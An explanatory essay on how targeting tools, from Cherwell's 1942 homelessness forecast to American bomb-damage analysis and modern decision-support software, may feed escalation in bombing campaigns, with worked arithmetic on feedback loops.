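# Targeting tools and escalation in bombing campaigns, from 1942 to 2026

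## What a targeting tool is and how it could feed escalation

A targeting tool is any formal method that forecasts bomb damage, scores places or people, or proposes what to strike. Air forces have used such tools since the Second World War, when scientists began to apply statistics to bombing raids. Their work grew into operations research, the use of measurement and mathematics to improve how an operation is run. The first tools were tables and memoranda. Computers were also in use by the late 1960s, and since 2017 the American military has added machine learning, in which software finds patterns in many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

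The newest tools are recommendation systems, software that ranks or proposes targets or weapons for a person to approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. The paper argues that writers should name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of software may not apply to another. The same is true of older tools. A forecast of how much damage a raid will do has little in common with a program that picks out vehicles in drone video, except that either may lead someone to bomb more.

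A tool's results may lead an air force to bomb more, and the bombing may then change the tool's later results. If both happen, the bombing and the results could drive each other upward without anyone having decided on a larger campaign.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

American forces divide targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is, and engaging it means acting against it. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on American targeting software, traces it back to four steps in the Second World War (find, fix, fight, finish), which the US Air Force had expanded to six by the 1990s.

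The six verbs suit a target that turns up during a day's operations. *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint targeting manual, sets out a longer cycle for planned targets. It and NATO's *AJP-3.9* define targeting in nearly the same words, as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each.

In an imaginary case, a commander first sets an objective, such as keeping the enemy's aircraft on the ground, and issues guidance on priorities and limits. Analysts then study the enemy's fuel supply as a system and rate one fuel depot for criticality and vulnerability. Criticality covers how much the enemy depends on the depot, how long the enemy could operate before its loss had an effect, how much fuel passes through it and how quickly engineers could restore it. Vulnerability covers factors such as reserves, spare capacity, the spacing of the tanks and the strength of the walls.

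If the depot looks worth pursuing, it goes onto a list of candidates. A board checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may fight. If it passes, it moves to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if someone has attached a condition, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places sit on a separate no-strike list. A target list is therefore a record of what forces may strike, with supporting information for each entry, and not an order to strike. Under NATO's manual, calling something a "target" does not give legal permission to attack it, and a legal assessment must come before any attack.

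The next step is nomination, the proposal of a target for approval. One of the air, land or naval commands nominates the depot for a given period, and staff merge all the nominations into a single ranked list for the commander. If the draft list holds more targets than the available forces can reach, planners draw a cut line where they estimate resources will run out. The line matters for escalation because a tool that adds a thousand targets below it adds few strikes or none.

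Specialists use forecasts when they choose the weapon. They enter the depot's size, shape and hardness, and the bomb's angle of fall, into models that estimate the probability of damage or the number of aircraft needed for a given level of damage. The forecasts also include a casualty estimate, which is the number of civilians the planned strike is expected to kill. Under *JP 3-60*, the decision cannot rest on that number alone, and a strike whose expected harm exceeds the theatre's criteria goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

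Damage assessment follows the strike and is the attempt to find out what the bombs hit and with what effect. It also produces a recommendation on whether to attack again, which brings the targeting cycle back to its start.

Militaries now use software at several of these steps. *Kill Chain* describes how models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's machine-learning programme, detect objects in imagery, and the system then gives an officer ranked options for which aircraft and munition to use. Wood and colleagues report two common objections to decision-support software. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and the other is action bias, the preference for doing something over waiting. When the software suggests a strike, both biases make the officer more likely to approve it.

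Assessment is difficult because the aim of a campaign, such as a weaker enemy or a shorter war, is hard to measure. Staffs therefore use a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for the aim, such as trucks claimed destroyed. *JP 3-60* cautions against "simply servicing a list of targets", which suggests that staffs sometimes do this.

### Four senses of escalation

In strategic writing, escalation usually means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a line. For bombing this is too loose, since a campaign can grow in one respect while it shrinks in another. The word can mean any of the following:

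- a rise in the number of strikes;
- a widening of what forces may strike, as when a list of airfields comes to include power stations;
- an extension to new territory;
- a loosening of limits on civilian harm, as when a commander raises the number of expected deaths that a strike may carry without higher approval.

Each kind of escalation is recorded in different documents. Strike numbers appear in counts of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft on one mission), target categories in targeting guidance, territory in operations orders, and casualty limits in the rules of engagement. An air force could double its strikes under stricter casualty rules, and calling that "escalation" without specifying the kind would mislead readers.

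A tool can also affect some of these more easily than others. It can plausibly raise the number of strikes directly by speeding up the work on each target. But in the American cycle, commanders and political leaders set territory and casualty limits in guidance before any analyst rates a target, so a tool could change those limits only by influencing the people who write the guidance.

### What counts as feedback

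Feedback in the strict sense needs three links, all of which have to hold:

1. The tool's output raises the amount of force.
2. The force changes the world or the records.
3. The changed data raise the tool's next output.

Suppose a tool scores districts by the number of hostile incidents in them, and the air force sends more sorties to districts with high scores. Crews who fly over a district more often will report more incidents there, and the score climbs although the enemy has done nothing new. Here only the records have changed. The world would have changed if villagers who had lost their homes joined the enemy and attacks became more frequent. Either change closes the loop, and nobody could tell which had happened by looking at the score. (The Hamlet Evaluation System, with which American officials graded the security of South Vietnamese villages, was a real score of roughly this type.)

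Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which strikes change the tool's inputs so that it recommends more strikes. In balancing feedback, the results of strikes lead to fewer strikes or tighter limits. In the simplest case, a depot burns down and comes off the target list. *JP 3-60* describes another case, in which planners misjudge how local civilians or foreign opinion will react and then face more restrictions on what they may hit and when. Both kinds of feedback can operate in the same campaign, and the balancing kind may be stronger.

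A rise in strikes may have explanations other than a feedback loop. One is a one-way effect, in which the tool increases the number of strikes but the strikes do not affect the tool, so the increase does not reinforce itself. For example, a forecast might persuade a cabinet to begin a campaign and then not be used again. Such an effect can be large, even larger than that of a weak loop.

A common cause is harder to rule out. A government that decides to expand a war will probably pay for more bombers and more analysts. The targeting tool and the bombing then grow together, and it looks as if the tool increased the bombing, even though both grew because of the same political decision.

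A strike can provoke retaliation, which can provoke another strike, even when neither side uses a targeting tool. A note by RAND, the American research organisation, identifies six factors that make escalation hard to control. The first two are the desire to win, or at least not to lose, and a growth in what the sides believe to be at stake, neither of which depends on a tool. Retaliation becomes part of a tool's loop only when the enemy's attacks enter the tool's data, raise its output, and so lead to strikes that commanders would not have ordered otherwise.

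### How much a loop can add

The strength of a loop is measured by its gain, the average number of further strikes that one strike causes through the loop. Suppose half of all strikes miss, assessors spot every miss, and each miss leads to exactly one repeat strike. The gain is then 0.5. A hundred first strikes lead to 50 repeats, those lead to 25, those lead to 12 or 13, and so on, for a total of 200 strikes including the first hundred. For any gain below 1, the total is the number of first strikes divided by (1 − gain).

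| Gain | Strikes in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | about 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100, 90, 81, 73 | about 650 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 100, 110, 121, 133 | about 1,590 | no limit |

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic affects how one reads a real campaign. Below 1, the gain equals the share of all strikes that the loop accounts for, so a gain of 0.5 means half of them and 0.9 means nine in ten. Small errors in estimating the gain matter more as it nears 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 22 strikes to the final total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds a thousand. At 1 or above, the strikes do not die out and continue until aircraft or munitions run out. A real gain would not stay constant for long, since targets burn, crews tire and commanders change their minds.

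A close relative of the gain appears in police work. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, examined PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur on the assumption that crimes have aftershocks, as earthquakes do. PredPol estimates the crime rate in a region at time t as

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the background rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times tᵢ, ω is the speed at which an aftershock fades, and θ is its strength. Added up over all later time, each incident contributes θ further incidents, which is the role the gain plays above. The likeness stops there. PredPol's θ is an assumption about how crimes follow crimes and does not measure what patrols do to the data.

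The same study shows how a loop behaves when the total is fixed. In its simplest model, a single police officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area, represents the records. The officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovered a crime. If the true crime rates are 10% in one area and 11% in the other, dividing visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to the busier area about 52 days in every 100. In the model, the officer ends up going there every day, because each visit to the busier area is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit there more likely. Even with identical crime rates, the long-run split is random rather than even, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

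The model never adds a second officer, and an air force that can fly at most 100 sorties a day has a similar limit. A loop might shift its sorties between two districts from 50 and 50 to 90 and 10. That would be disastrous for the district receiving 90 and could even send aircraft into new territory, but the daily total would still be 100, so a count of sorties alone would show no escalation. If commanders use a long target list to argue to their government that they need more bombers, the loop could also raise the limit, though over years instead of days.

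Outside information weakens such a loop. Ensign and colleagues also let residents report crimes, so some data came from both areas no matter where the officer went. This reduced the runaway effect, but removing it required changing how the program handled its inputs. In war, the equivalent would be evidence about damage or enemy activity from people the tool had not sent.

The first question for each campaign is which links in the loop are documented. An order or a minute that cites the tool's result is evidence for the step from output to force. Evidence for the steps from force to data and back to output requires later results from the same tool and some reason to think that the strikes altered them. The second question is whether the increase in force would have happened anyway. Dates help answer this, because a decision made before the tool's result cannot have followed from it. Comparisons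 with places or periods in which the same air force bombed without the tool also help.

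## Forecasting bomb damage: Britain's decision to attack German cities

A justifying forecast estimates what a proposed campaign will achieve, and supporters use it to win approval or resources. Britain's Air Staff, the officers who directed the Royal Air Force (RAF), relied on several such forecasts in 1941 and 1942. The best known was in a memorandum of 30 March 1942 by Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser. He estimated that British bombers could make about a third of all Germans homeless by the middle of 1943. The RAF had received orders to attack German cities six weeks before the memorandum, although popular accounts often trace the bombing to it.

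### What the photographs showed

Early in the war Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range bombing force, had little evidence of its results beyond what returning crews reported. By 1941 some bombers carried cameras, and that August, on Cherwell's initiative, a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt examined 633 photographs from night raids in June and July, along with operational summaries. He checked whether each aircraft whose crew claimed to have attacked the target had come within five miles of it.

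| Raids | Share of claimed attacks within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

A five-mile radius is a generous test. It covers more than 75 square miles, so many crews who passed had probably bombed open country. The table also leaves out crews who set off but never claimed an attack. Counting them cuts each share by a third, to about two in nine of all the aircraft that set out and about one in fifteen of those sent to the Ruhr.

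Senior officers in Bomber Command criticised the sample, which covered about a tenth of sorties in two months of poor weather. Crews had also taken nearly half of the photographs at some moment other than the bombing. One officer suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later said that the best crews got them, which would mean the true record was even worse. Post-war studies supported Butt's general findings, showing that 49% of the bombs the command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

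Butt finished his report on 18 August 1941, the month after the Air Staff ordered bombers to attack nine railway targets in and around the Ruhr on moonlit nights. The planners had assumed an average aiming error of 600 yards and expected about one in six of the high-explosive bombs carried to a target to hit it. Butt found that nine in ten crews who claimed to have bombed a Ruhr target had been more than five miles away. If he was right, far fewer bombs would hit than the planners expected.

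### From railway yards to whole towns

The Air Staff responded to Butt's report by putting more effort into navigation, and a radio aid called Gee entered general service in March 1942. It also looked for targets that crews could find without such help, which meant towns. Britain could instead have cut back night bombing until crews could navigate. The July orders had already sent bombers against six cities on nights unsuitable for attacking railways, so after the report Britain was dropping the precise half of an existing policy. This was still escalation in the sense of widening what forces may strike, and it followed evidence that the bombing was failing.

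Planners at the Air Ministry now needed a new way to forecast damage. They based their forecasts on the German raids on Britain, especially the raid on Coventry of 14 November 1940, when German aircraft dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. The planners compiled an "index of activity" meant to measure both physical damage and absence from work through fear or fatigue. They estimated that Coventry's index had fallen 63% by the next morning and took 35 days to recover. They supposed that four or five such raids in succession would reduce a town's activity to zero and that a sixth would make recovery impossible.

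In September 1941 they applied the Coventry figure to 43 German towns with about 15 million inhabitants:

- one ton for every 800 people comes to 18,750 tons a month;
- if only a quarter of the aircraft sent attack the target, 75,000 tons must leave the ground;
- with three tons per aircraft and 100 sorties per squadron each month, that takes 250 squadrons;
- at 16 aircraft per squadron, the total is 4,000 heavy bombers.

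Bomber Command seldom had many more than 400 operational front-line aircraft in 1942. The plan also gave each town about 30 days to recover between raids, with six raids spread over six months. Coventry had recovered in only 35 days, so the plan would work only if each raid slowed the recovery from the previous one.

The fewer crews who reached the target, the more bombers the calculation required, so Butt's evidence of failure could support the case for a larger force. Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, told Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months. Churchill pointed out that if every bomb hit, instead of one in four, the existing force would in effect be four times as large. He also distrusted the forecast itself. In October he reminded Portal that officials had provided 750,000 hospital beds (250,000 in his memoirs) for air-raid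 casualties before the war, and that the country had never needed more than 6,000.

### Cherwell's multiplication

Cherwell's memorandum is about a page long. The text ministers received on 9 April, which survives as *Estimation of bombing effect* (1942), sets out a method simple enough to check by hand.

He wrote that raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns showed that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected a new bomber to fly nearly 14 sorties before it was lost and carry about three tons each time, or about 40 tons in all. If dropped on built-up areas, those 40 tons would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

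British factories expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and Cherwell assumed that half of their total load would land on built-up areas. Over 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Written out in full, the calculation is

10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons

200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million people homeless

The lower figure is about nine-tenths of the 22 million and the upper one is nearly double that total, so Cherwell could say that the great majority would lose their homes. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing a house more than losing friends or even relatives, and that Hull had shown signs of strain with only a tenth of its houses demolished. He had little doubt that ten times that harm in each of the 58 towns would "break the spirit of the people".

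The memorandum does not forecast deaths. It also does not single out working-class housing, although one well-known post-war account claims it does. The Air Ministry's railway plan of April 1941 did use such language, proposing attacks on "large working class and industrial areas in the towns" on nights without clear moonlight.

The forecast is the product of its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result, and modest cuts to several can reduce it to a fraction of its original size.

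| Change to Cherwell's inputs | Tons on built-up areas | People homeless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 20–40 million |
| 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000 | 140,000 | 14–28 million |
| A lifetime load of 20 tons instead of 40 | 100,000 | 10–20 million |
| A quarter of the load on target instead of half | 100,000 | 10–20 million |
| All three | 35,000 | 3.5–7 million |

The method also assumes that the thousadth ton on a town does as much damage as the first, though later bombs often fall on houses already in ruins. If bombs land at random and x is the share of homes destroyed according to simple multiplication, the share hit at least once is 1 − e^(−x). For Cherwell's lower figure, x is about 0.91, and the number of homeless falls from 20 million to about 13 million. His upper figure falls from 40 million to about 18 million. With this correction alone, most of the 22 million would still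 lose their homes, so it weakens his case less than doubts about accuracy do.

Butt had found that only a quarter of claimed attacks on Germany came within five miles of the target, and the Air Staff's own plan of September 1941 assumed that a quarter of aircraft would attack the target. Cherwell, who had prompted Butt's inquiry, now assumed half. He wrote that the 58 towns "should be easy to find and hit" with modern equipment, which in practice meant Gee. On the night of 22 April the RAF tested this by sending 69 aircraft to Cologne with orders to bomb on their Gee readings alone. The Canadian official history records that some bombs hit the city and others fell as far as ten miles away. Even a good Gee reading could only place an aircraft within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide.

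### What Tizard and Blackett disputed

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the government on air matters, examined the inputs in a paper of 20 April. The production programme provided for 8,804 bombers, but 689 of these were due to go to Coastal Command for the war at sea, which left 8,115. In Tizard's experience, factories delivered at most 85% of their programme, so he expected Bomber Command to receive about 7,000.

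He also objected to the assumption of 14 sorties per bomber. If every new bomber flew until it was lost, Britain would end the period with a front line no larger than the one it had started with, which he called "quite unthinkable". Allowing for both points, he halved the tonnage that the force could deliver. He thought it unsafe to expect more than a quarter of the bombs to hit their targets, because Gee had a limited range and the Germans would eventually counter it. That left at most 50,000 tons falling on built-up areas, a quarter of Cherwell's figure. At Cherwell's rate of damage, this would make 5 to 10 million people homeless.

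Patrick Blackett, a physicist and the Royal Navy's chief scientist, judged the estimate 600% too high. Taken literally, this would put the correct figure at a seventh of Cherwell's, or roughly 3 to 6 million people.

Cherwell conceded the numbers but kept his conclusion. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly because the production forecast had been better in March, and partly to save Churchill from having to do arithmetic. Even if the German towns suffered only three or four times what Hull and Birmingham had suffered, as Tizard calculated, he thought the effect would be "catastrophic". His support for the policy therefore did not depend on his original forecast, since he still held to it when the expected damage was cut to a quarter.

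Tizard accepted that the damage would be great but denied that it would be decisive by mid-1943, and he feared that Britain might meanwhile lose the war at sea for lack of aircraft. He told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy and that it could be decisive on the scale the Air Staff had once proposed, with 4,000 front-line bombers and 1,000 replacements a month. Tizard and Lord Cherwell therefore agreed on more than their later reputations suggest. They disagreed about what to do with a force that everyone knew would be smaller than that.

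### The Hull and Birmingham survey

Cherwell cited research into the German raids on Hull and Birmingham to support his figure for damage per ton and his remarks on morale. The zoologist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal led the research for the Ministry of Home Security. According to the outline in the ministry's *The Birmingham survey Oct. 1941-May 1942* (1942), the investigators wanted to estimate the total material effect of a raid on an inland town, how much production the town lost and how fast production recovered.

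Cherwell was drawing on research in progress when he wrote his memorandum on 30 March 1942. In February, Butt (1942), in *Letter, D.M.B. Butt to SZ*, had asked Zuckerman to define figures on casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density that Zuckerman had prepared for Cherwell, but Butt did not anticipate the survey's results. Cherwell could have seen a draft dated 13 March, which is in the file *Casualty survey reports by SZ and J.D. Bernal* (1942). The finished report, the Ministry of Home Security's *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), is dated 8 April, nine days after Cherwell wrote his memorandum and one day before the memorandum went to the ministers on the Defence Committee. The ministers could in principle have had the full report alongside it.

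The survey of Birmingham and Hull would have mattered most for judging whether destroying houses would break morale. In Birmingham, the raids killed about 2,000 people, or 0.2% of the population, and seriously damaged 18,000 houses. Yet Zuckerman and Bernal (1942), in *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham and Hull*, rated the effect on work and morale as low. The survey could therefore provide a reasonable estimate of homes lost per ton of bombs, but it did not support the claim that losing homes would break a population's morale.

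Cherwell could have answered that Birmingham had suffered far less than he proposed to inflict on German towns, and that a population that withstands light bombing may still give way under bombing ten times as heavy. Nineteen years later, Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times'*, recalled that Cherwell took the small effect on Birmingham's morale and output as a reason to bomb German cities much more heavily. Bernal was defending his own survey and siding with Tizard, so his memory of Cherwell's motives calls for some caution. But if his account is accurate, the survey could hardly have counted against the campaign, because Cherwell would presumably also have taken signs of collapse in Birmingham as support for bombing.

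### Whether the paper decided the policy

The RAF received its orders first. On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff directed Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, its main target. The first cities to be attacked were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. Portal added a note the next day to make sure crews aimed at the built-up areas, not the dockyards or aircraft factories within them. A speaker at an RAF Museum symposium observed that controversy over the offensive has centred on Harris, but Harris took command on 22 February, eight days after the directive. By 30 March his crews had attacked Essen and burned much of the old port of Lübeck.

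The Air Staff had already reasoned from bomb damage in British towns in its own calculations of September 1941, so it did not need Cherwell's method. When Cherwell's paper arrived, John Baker, the director of bomber operations, compared its tonnage with an estimate by another senior airman, Arthur Tedder. On 2 April Baker reported that the two figures differed only slightly, and he agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough to do decisive damage to Germany (Baker, 1942, *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*).

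Cherwell's paper could still affect the size and survival of the offensive, both of which were in doubt in March 1942. The Admiralty wanted bomber squadrons for the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. Sir Stafford Cripps, newly in the government, told the House of Commons on 25 February that the policy was under review now that Russia and the United States were in the war. A. V. Hill, a scientist and member of Parliament, had argued the day before that the worst month of German bombing reduced British production by about as much as the Easter holidays did. The Defence Committee had accepted area bombing in principle in 1941 but never ruled on the new programme.

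Cherwell saw Churchill constantly and had far more influence with him than Tizard did, so his support at that moment helped the Air Staff defend its position. Sinclair and Portal called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing". They also told Churchill that it required the full number of bombers, 13 or 14 sorties from each, half of the bombs on target and no diversions to other tasks. Bomber Command was asking for these same conditions but did not get all of them, and during 1942 it gave up six squadrons to Coastal Command.

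The paper did not end the argument. In April the government asked a High Court judge, Sir John Singleton, what the bombing was likely to achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He could not establish how badly the German raids had hurt British output or morale, so he had no basis for estimating the effect on Germany. He doubted that bombing alone could win the war, but also doubted that Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of it if the Russians held. Both sides found support in his report. On 30 May about a thousand bombers damaged roughly a third of the area of Cologne, and that raid did more for Bomber Command's standing than any of these papers.

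Cherwell's memorandum therefore looks like a defence of a policy already in force. It may have made the offensive larger, but no document quantifies this effect. The results of British bombing in Germany could not feed back into the forecast, because it used only damage from air raids on Britain, British production plans and German population figures from 1938.

In October 1942 the foreign secretary, Eden (1942), concluded in *The effects of air raids on German civilian morale* that raids had dented morale but had not weakened loyalty to the government outside the areas directly hit. The reasoning Bernal attributed to Cherwell would have made this, too, an argument for heavier raids. Fuller evidence came only after the war, from inquiries such as the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*. By then it was clear that Germany had not collapsed in 1943 and that its people had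 withstood the bombing better than even Tizard had expected.

### The case that did not rest on the forecast

Defenders of the offensive can concede most of this and still think it was right. In the summer of 1941 Britain had no army on the continent apart from a few outposts, and the Chiefs of Staff saw no other way to strike at Germany itself. In October Portal reminded Churchill that the country had planned its war production around bombing, and said that if ministers no longer believed in it, they needed a new strategy without delay. Churchill replied that he had no intention of changing the policy. He objected to "expressing that confidence in terms of arithmetic", but he kept building the largest bomber force Britain could manage, so a forecast he did not believe is unlikely to explain his support.

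By 1942 the Air Staff could also argue that raids on German cities would encourage Russia, which was doing most of the fighting on land, and would force Germany to keep fighters, guns, searchlights and men at home. Singleton accepted that the raids would have this effect. The airmen also claimed that bombing the ports and yards where Germany built submarines would help the navy more than sending bombers to search the ocean.

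These arguments could hold even if fewer than a third of Germans lost their homes and German morale did not break. But they depend on the bombing being worth more than other uses of the same aircraft, which the Admiralty denied. Tizard agreed that the raids tied down German defences but thought a far smaller offensive would tie down as many. Cherwell's calculation does not help settle that dispute, because it includes no figures for German guns or fighters, or for the merchant ships that the same bombers might have protected.

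## Choosing targets and counting results: the American bombing of Germany and Japan

While Bomber Command attacked whole towns by night, the United States Army Air Forces planned to destroy individual factories by day. Crews used a mechanical bombsight to calculate their aim. Commanders chose the factories through target selection by analysis, which means comparing an enemy's industries to find those whose loss would do its forces the most harm in the time available. After each raid, staffs had to judge whether it had worked. Aerial photographs showed wrecked roofs and burnt streets, but the staffs wanted to know how much Germany or Japan could still produce.

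### Aiming with the Norden bombsight

The Norden bombsight was a mechanical computer of about 2,000 parts, including gyroscopes, gears and a telescope. The United States spent $1.1 billion on 90,000 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Norden Bombsight*. The bombardier, the crew member who aimed the bombs, entered the altitude, the airspeed and an estimate of the wind. He also set the time of fall and the trail for the type of bomb. The trail is the distance the bomb lands behind the aircraft because air resistance slows it.

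The Army Air Forces Board's *Handbook for Bombardiers* (1944) gives the calculation:

range = ground speed × time of fall − trail

tangent of the dropping angle = range ÷ altitude

The range is how far ahead of the release point the bomb lands. The dropping angle is the angle between straight down and the line to the target at the moment of release. Suppose a bomber at 20,000 feet has a ground speed of 225 miles an hour, or 330 feet a second, and its bomb takes 37 seconds to fall. The bomber travels 12,210 feet in that time. If the bomb lands 1,200 feet behind the bomber, a distance called the trail, the range is 11,010 feet and the dropping angle is about 29 degrees.

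Ground speed was the hardest of these quantities to find, because it depends on the wind. The bombardier pointed the telescope at the target, and a motor turned a prism at the speed the settings implied to keep the target in view. If the target drifted across the crosshairs, the settings were wrong, and he turned two knobs until it stayed still. The sight then had good measurements of ground speed and sideways drift. It steered the aircraft through the autopilot and released the bombs at the right angle.

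Small errors could make a bomb miss by hundreds of feet. In the example, releasing one second late carries the bomb 330 feet too far, and a 5% error in ground speed moves it about 610 feet. The bombardier also had to level the sight by eye, using a bubble like the one in a carpenter's level. According to the handbook, an error of one bubble length moves the bomb by 3.5% of the altitude, or 700 feet in the example.

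In pre-war tests, half the bombs landed within 150 feet of the target, but in combat in 1943 that distance grew to about 1,200 feet. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a civilian-led inquiry whose staff examined bombed plants and captured German records, found that only about 20% of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle of some 72 acres. That share peaked at 70% in February 1945.

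Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire explain part of the gap. German fighters also forced the bombers to fly in close formation for protection, so their bombs fell in a wide pattern and only some could hit a small factory. The computer calculated when to release the bombs for one aircraft on a steady course, which crews over Germany could seldom hold.

### How the analysts ranked industries

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked a group of officers and civilians to work out which German industries to bomb. The group became the Committee of Operations Analysts, whose members included lawyers, bankers and economists. In London, economists at the American embassy formed the Enemy Objectives Unit, which studied individual plants and advised on which buildings to hit. Both bodies compared industries by asking how large the enemy's stocks were, whether it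 could use something else or make the product elsewhere, how long repairs would take, and how soon the loss would affect the front. American analysts now ask much the same questions when they rate a target's criticality and vulnerability.

The shortage a raid causes is the output lost minus what the enemy can draw from stocks or save. Suppose a raid cuts an industry's output from 100 units a month to 50, and repairs take four months. The enemy loses 200 units. If it has 90 in stock and saves 15 a month by redesigning its equipment, it ends up 50 units short, and the shortage begins only in the third month. If repairs took two and a half months, there would be no shortage. A small mistake in estimating stocks or repair time could therefore make a useless target look vital.

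In its March 1943 report, the committee favoured heavy damage to a few essential industries over light damage to many. It listed aircraft first, ball bearings second and oil third. The Allied bombing plan issued that June also put the German aircraft industry first, with ball bearings as a complementary target.

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Almost every engine and vehicle needed ball bearings, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. Two hundred American bombers attacked the plants on 17 August 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Schweinfurt's production in September was 35% of its earlier level. If output elsewhere held steady, Germany's total production of bearings had fallen by about a third.

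The Americans lost 36 of the 200 aircraft. On 14 October they went back with 228 bombers and lost 62, or 27%. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, one bomb in ten on that raid landed within 500 feet of the target. The raid again severely damaged the plants, but the air force could not sustain such losses and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months. This was balancing feedback, but it came from the loss of aircraft and crews, not from the analysts' ranking.

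The Germans used the time to disperse production, draw on their stocks and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing. The bombs had also damaged the machines far less than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 bearing production was back to its old level, despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

The analysts were right that German industry could not do without bearings, but they underestimated how well it could cope with a temporary loss. However, the air force never carried out the sustained attack that their reasoning called for. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later said that continued raids would have crippled production. The two raids on Schweinfurt, flown several weeks apart and with heavy losses, were not enough to do so, and it remains unknown whether a longer series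 in quick succession would have been.

Attacks on aircraft factories showed even more clearly that damage to buildings could be a misleading measure of lost production. In late February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on these plants within a week, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than it had in January. The raids still helped the Allies, because German fighters came up to defend the factories and long-range American escorts shot them down in large numbers. Germany could not replace the experienced pilots it lost.

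### Oil or railways

Early in 1944 the Allies had to decide how their heavy bombers should prepare for the invasion of France. Solly Zuckerman, who had surveyed Birmingham and Hull, proposed bombing railway yards and repair shops in France and Belgium so that German reinforcements could not reach the coast. Arthur Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, supported him. Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack oil plants instead, and the Enemy Objectives Unit agreed. Its economists argued that German military trains used only a small part of the railways' capacity, so the Germans could cancel civilian traffic and keep the army moving. For attacks on transport, the unit preferred bridges to railway yards.

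Officials at a meeting on 25 March expected an oil campaign to take months to affect the fighting. Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, needed results in the first weeks after the landing, so he chose the railways. Spaatz still obtained permission for a first attack on the oil plants on 12 May, and the main offensive against them followed the invasion.

The attacks on Germany's synthetic fuel plants were the analysts' clearest success. The Survey found that the plants, which made fuel from coal, were producing 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began, 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany cut pilot training, and early in 1945 about 1,200 tanks massed against the Russians could not move for lack of petrol. The plants also made nitrogen for explosives, so the raids deprived Germany of that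 too.

Oil plants were not especially hard to repair. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid, but this time the bombers kept returning. They attacked it 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, compared with 12,000 tons on the ball-bearing plants. Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Whenever damage assessment showed that the plant was recovering, the bombers attacked again. Responding to repairs in this way prolonged the campaign against Leuna, but the raids depended on the plant's production and would have ended if the Germans had stopped repairing it.

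The railway campaign also succeeded, though much of its effect came after the argument of March 1944. The Survey judged the attempt to cut off traffic to the Normandy beaches "notably successful". It found no serious decline in the railways inside Germany until the much heavier attacks of September and October. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August to 214,000 in early March 1945, and deliveries of the coal that powered German industry fell with them. The Survey called this attack the decisive blow to the German economy.

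The investigators' findings for the main industries can be set against the analysts' questions.

| Target | Stocks and spare capacity | Recovery | Effect on Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | Substantial stocks and substitutes | Complete by autumn 1944 | None measurable on essential war production |
| Aircraft factories | Large spare capacity | Within weeks | Output rose during 1944 |
| Synthetic oil | Stocks nearly gone in six months | Rapid, but cut short by new raids | Severe fuel shortage |
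| Railways in Germany | Spare lines and yards | Brief, in November 1944 | Collapse of coal supply |
| Electric power | Very little | Slow and difficult, had it been needed | Never a main target |

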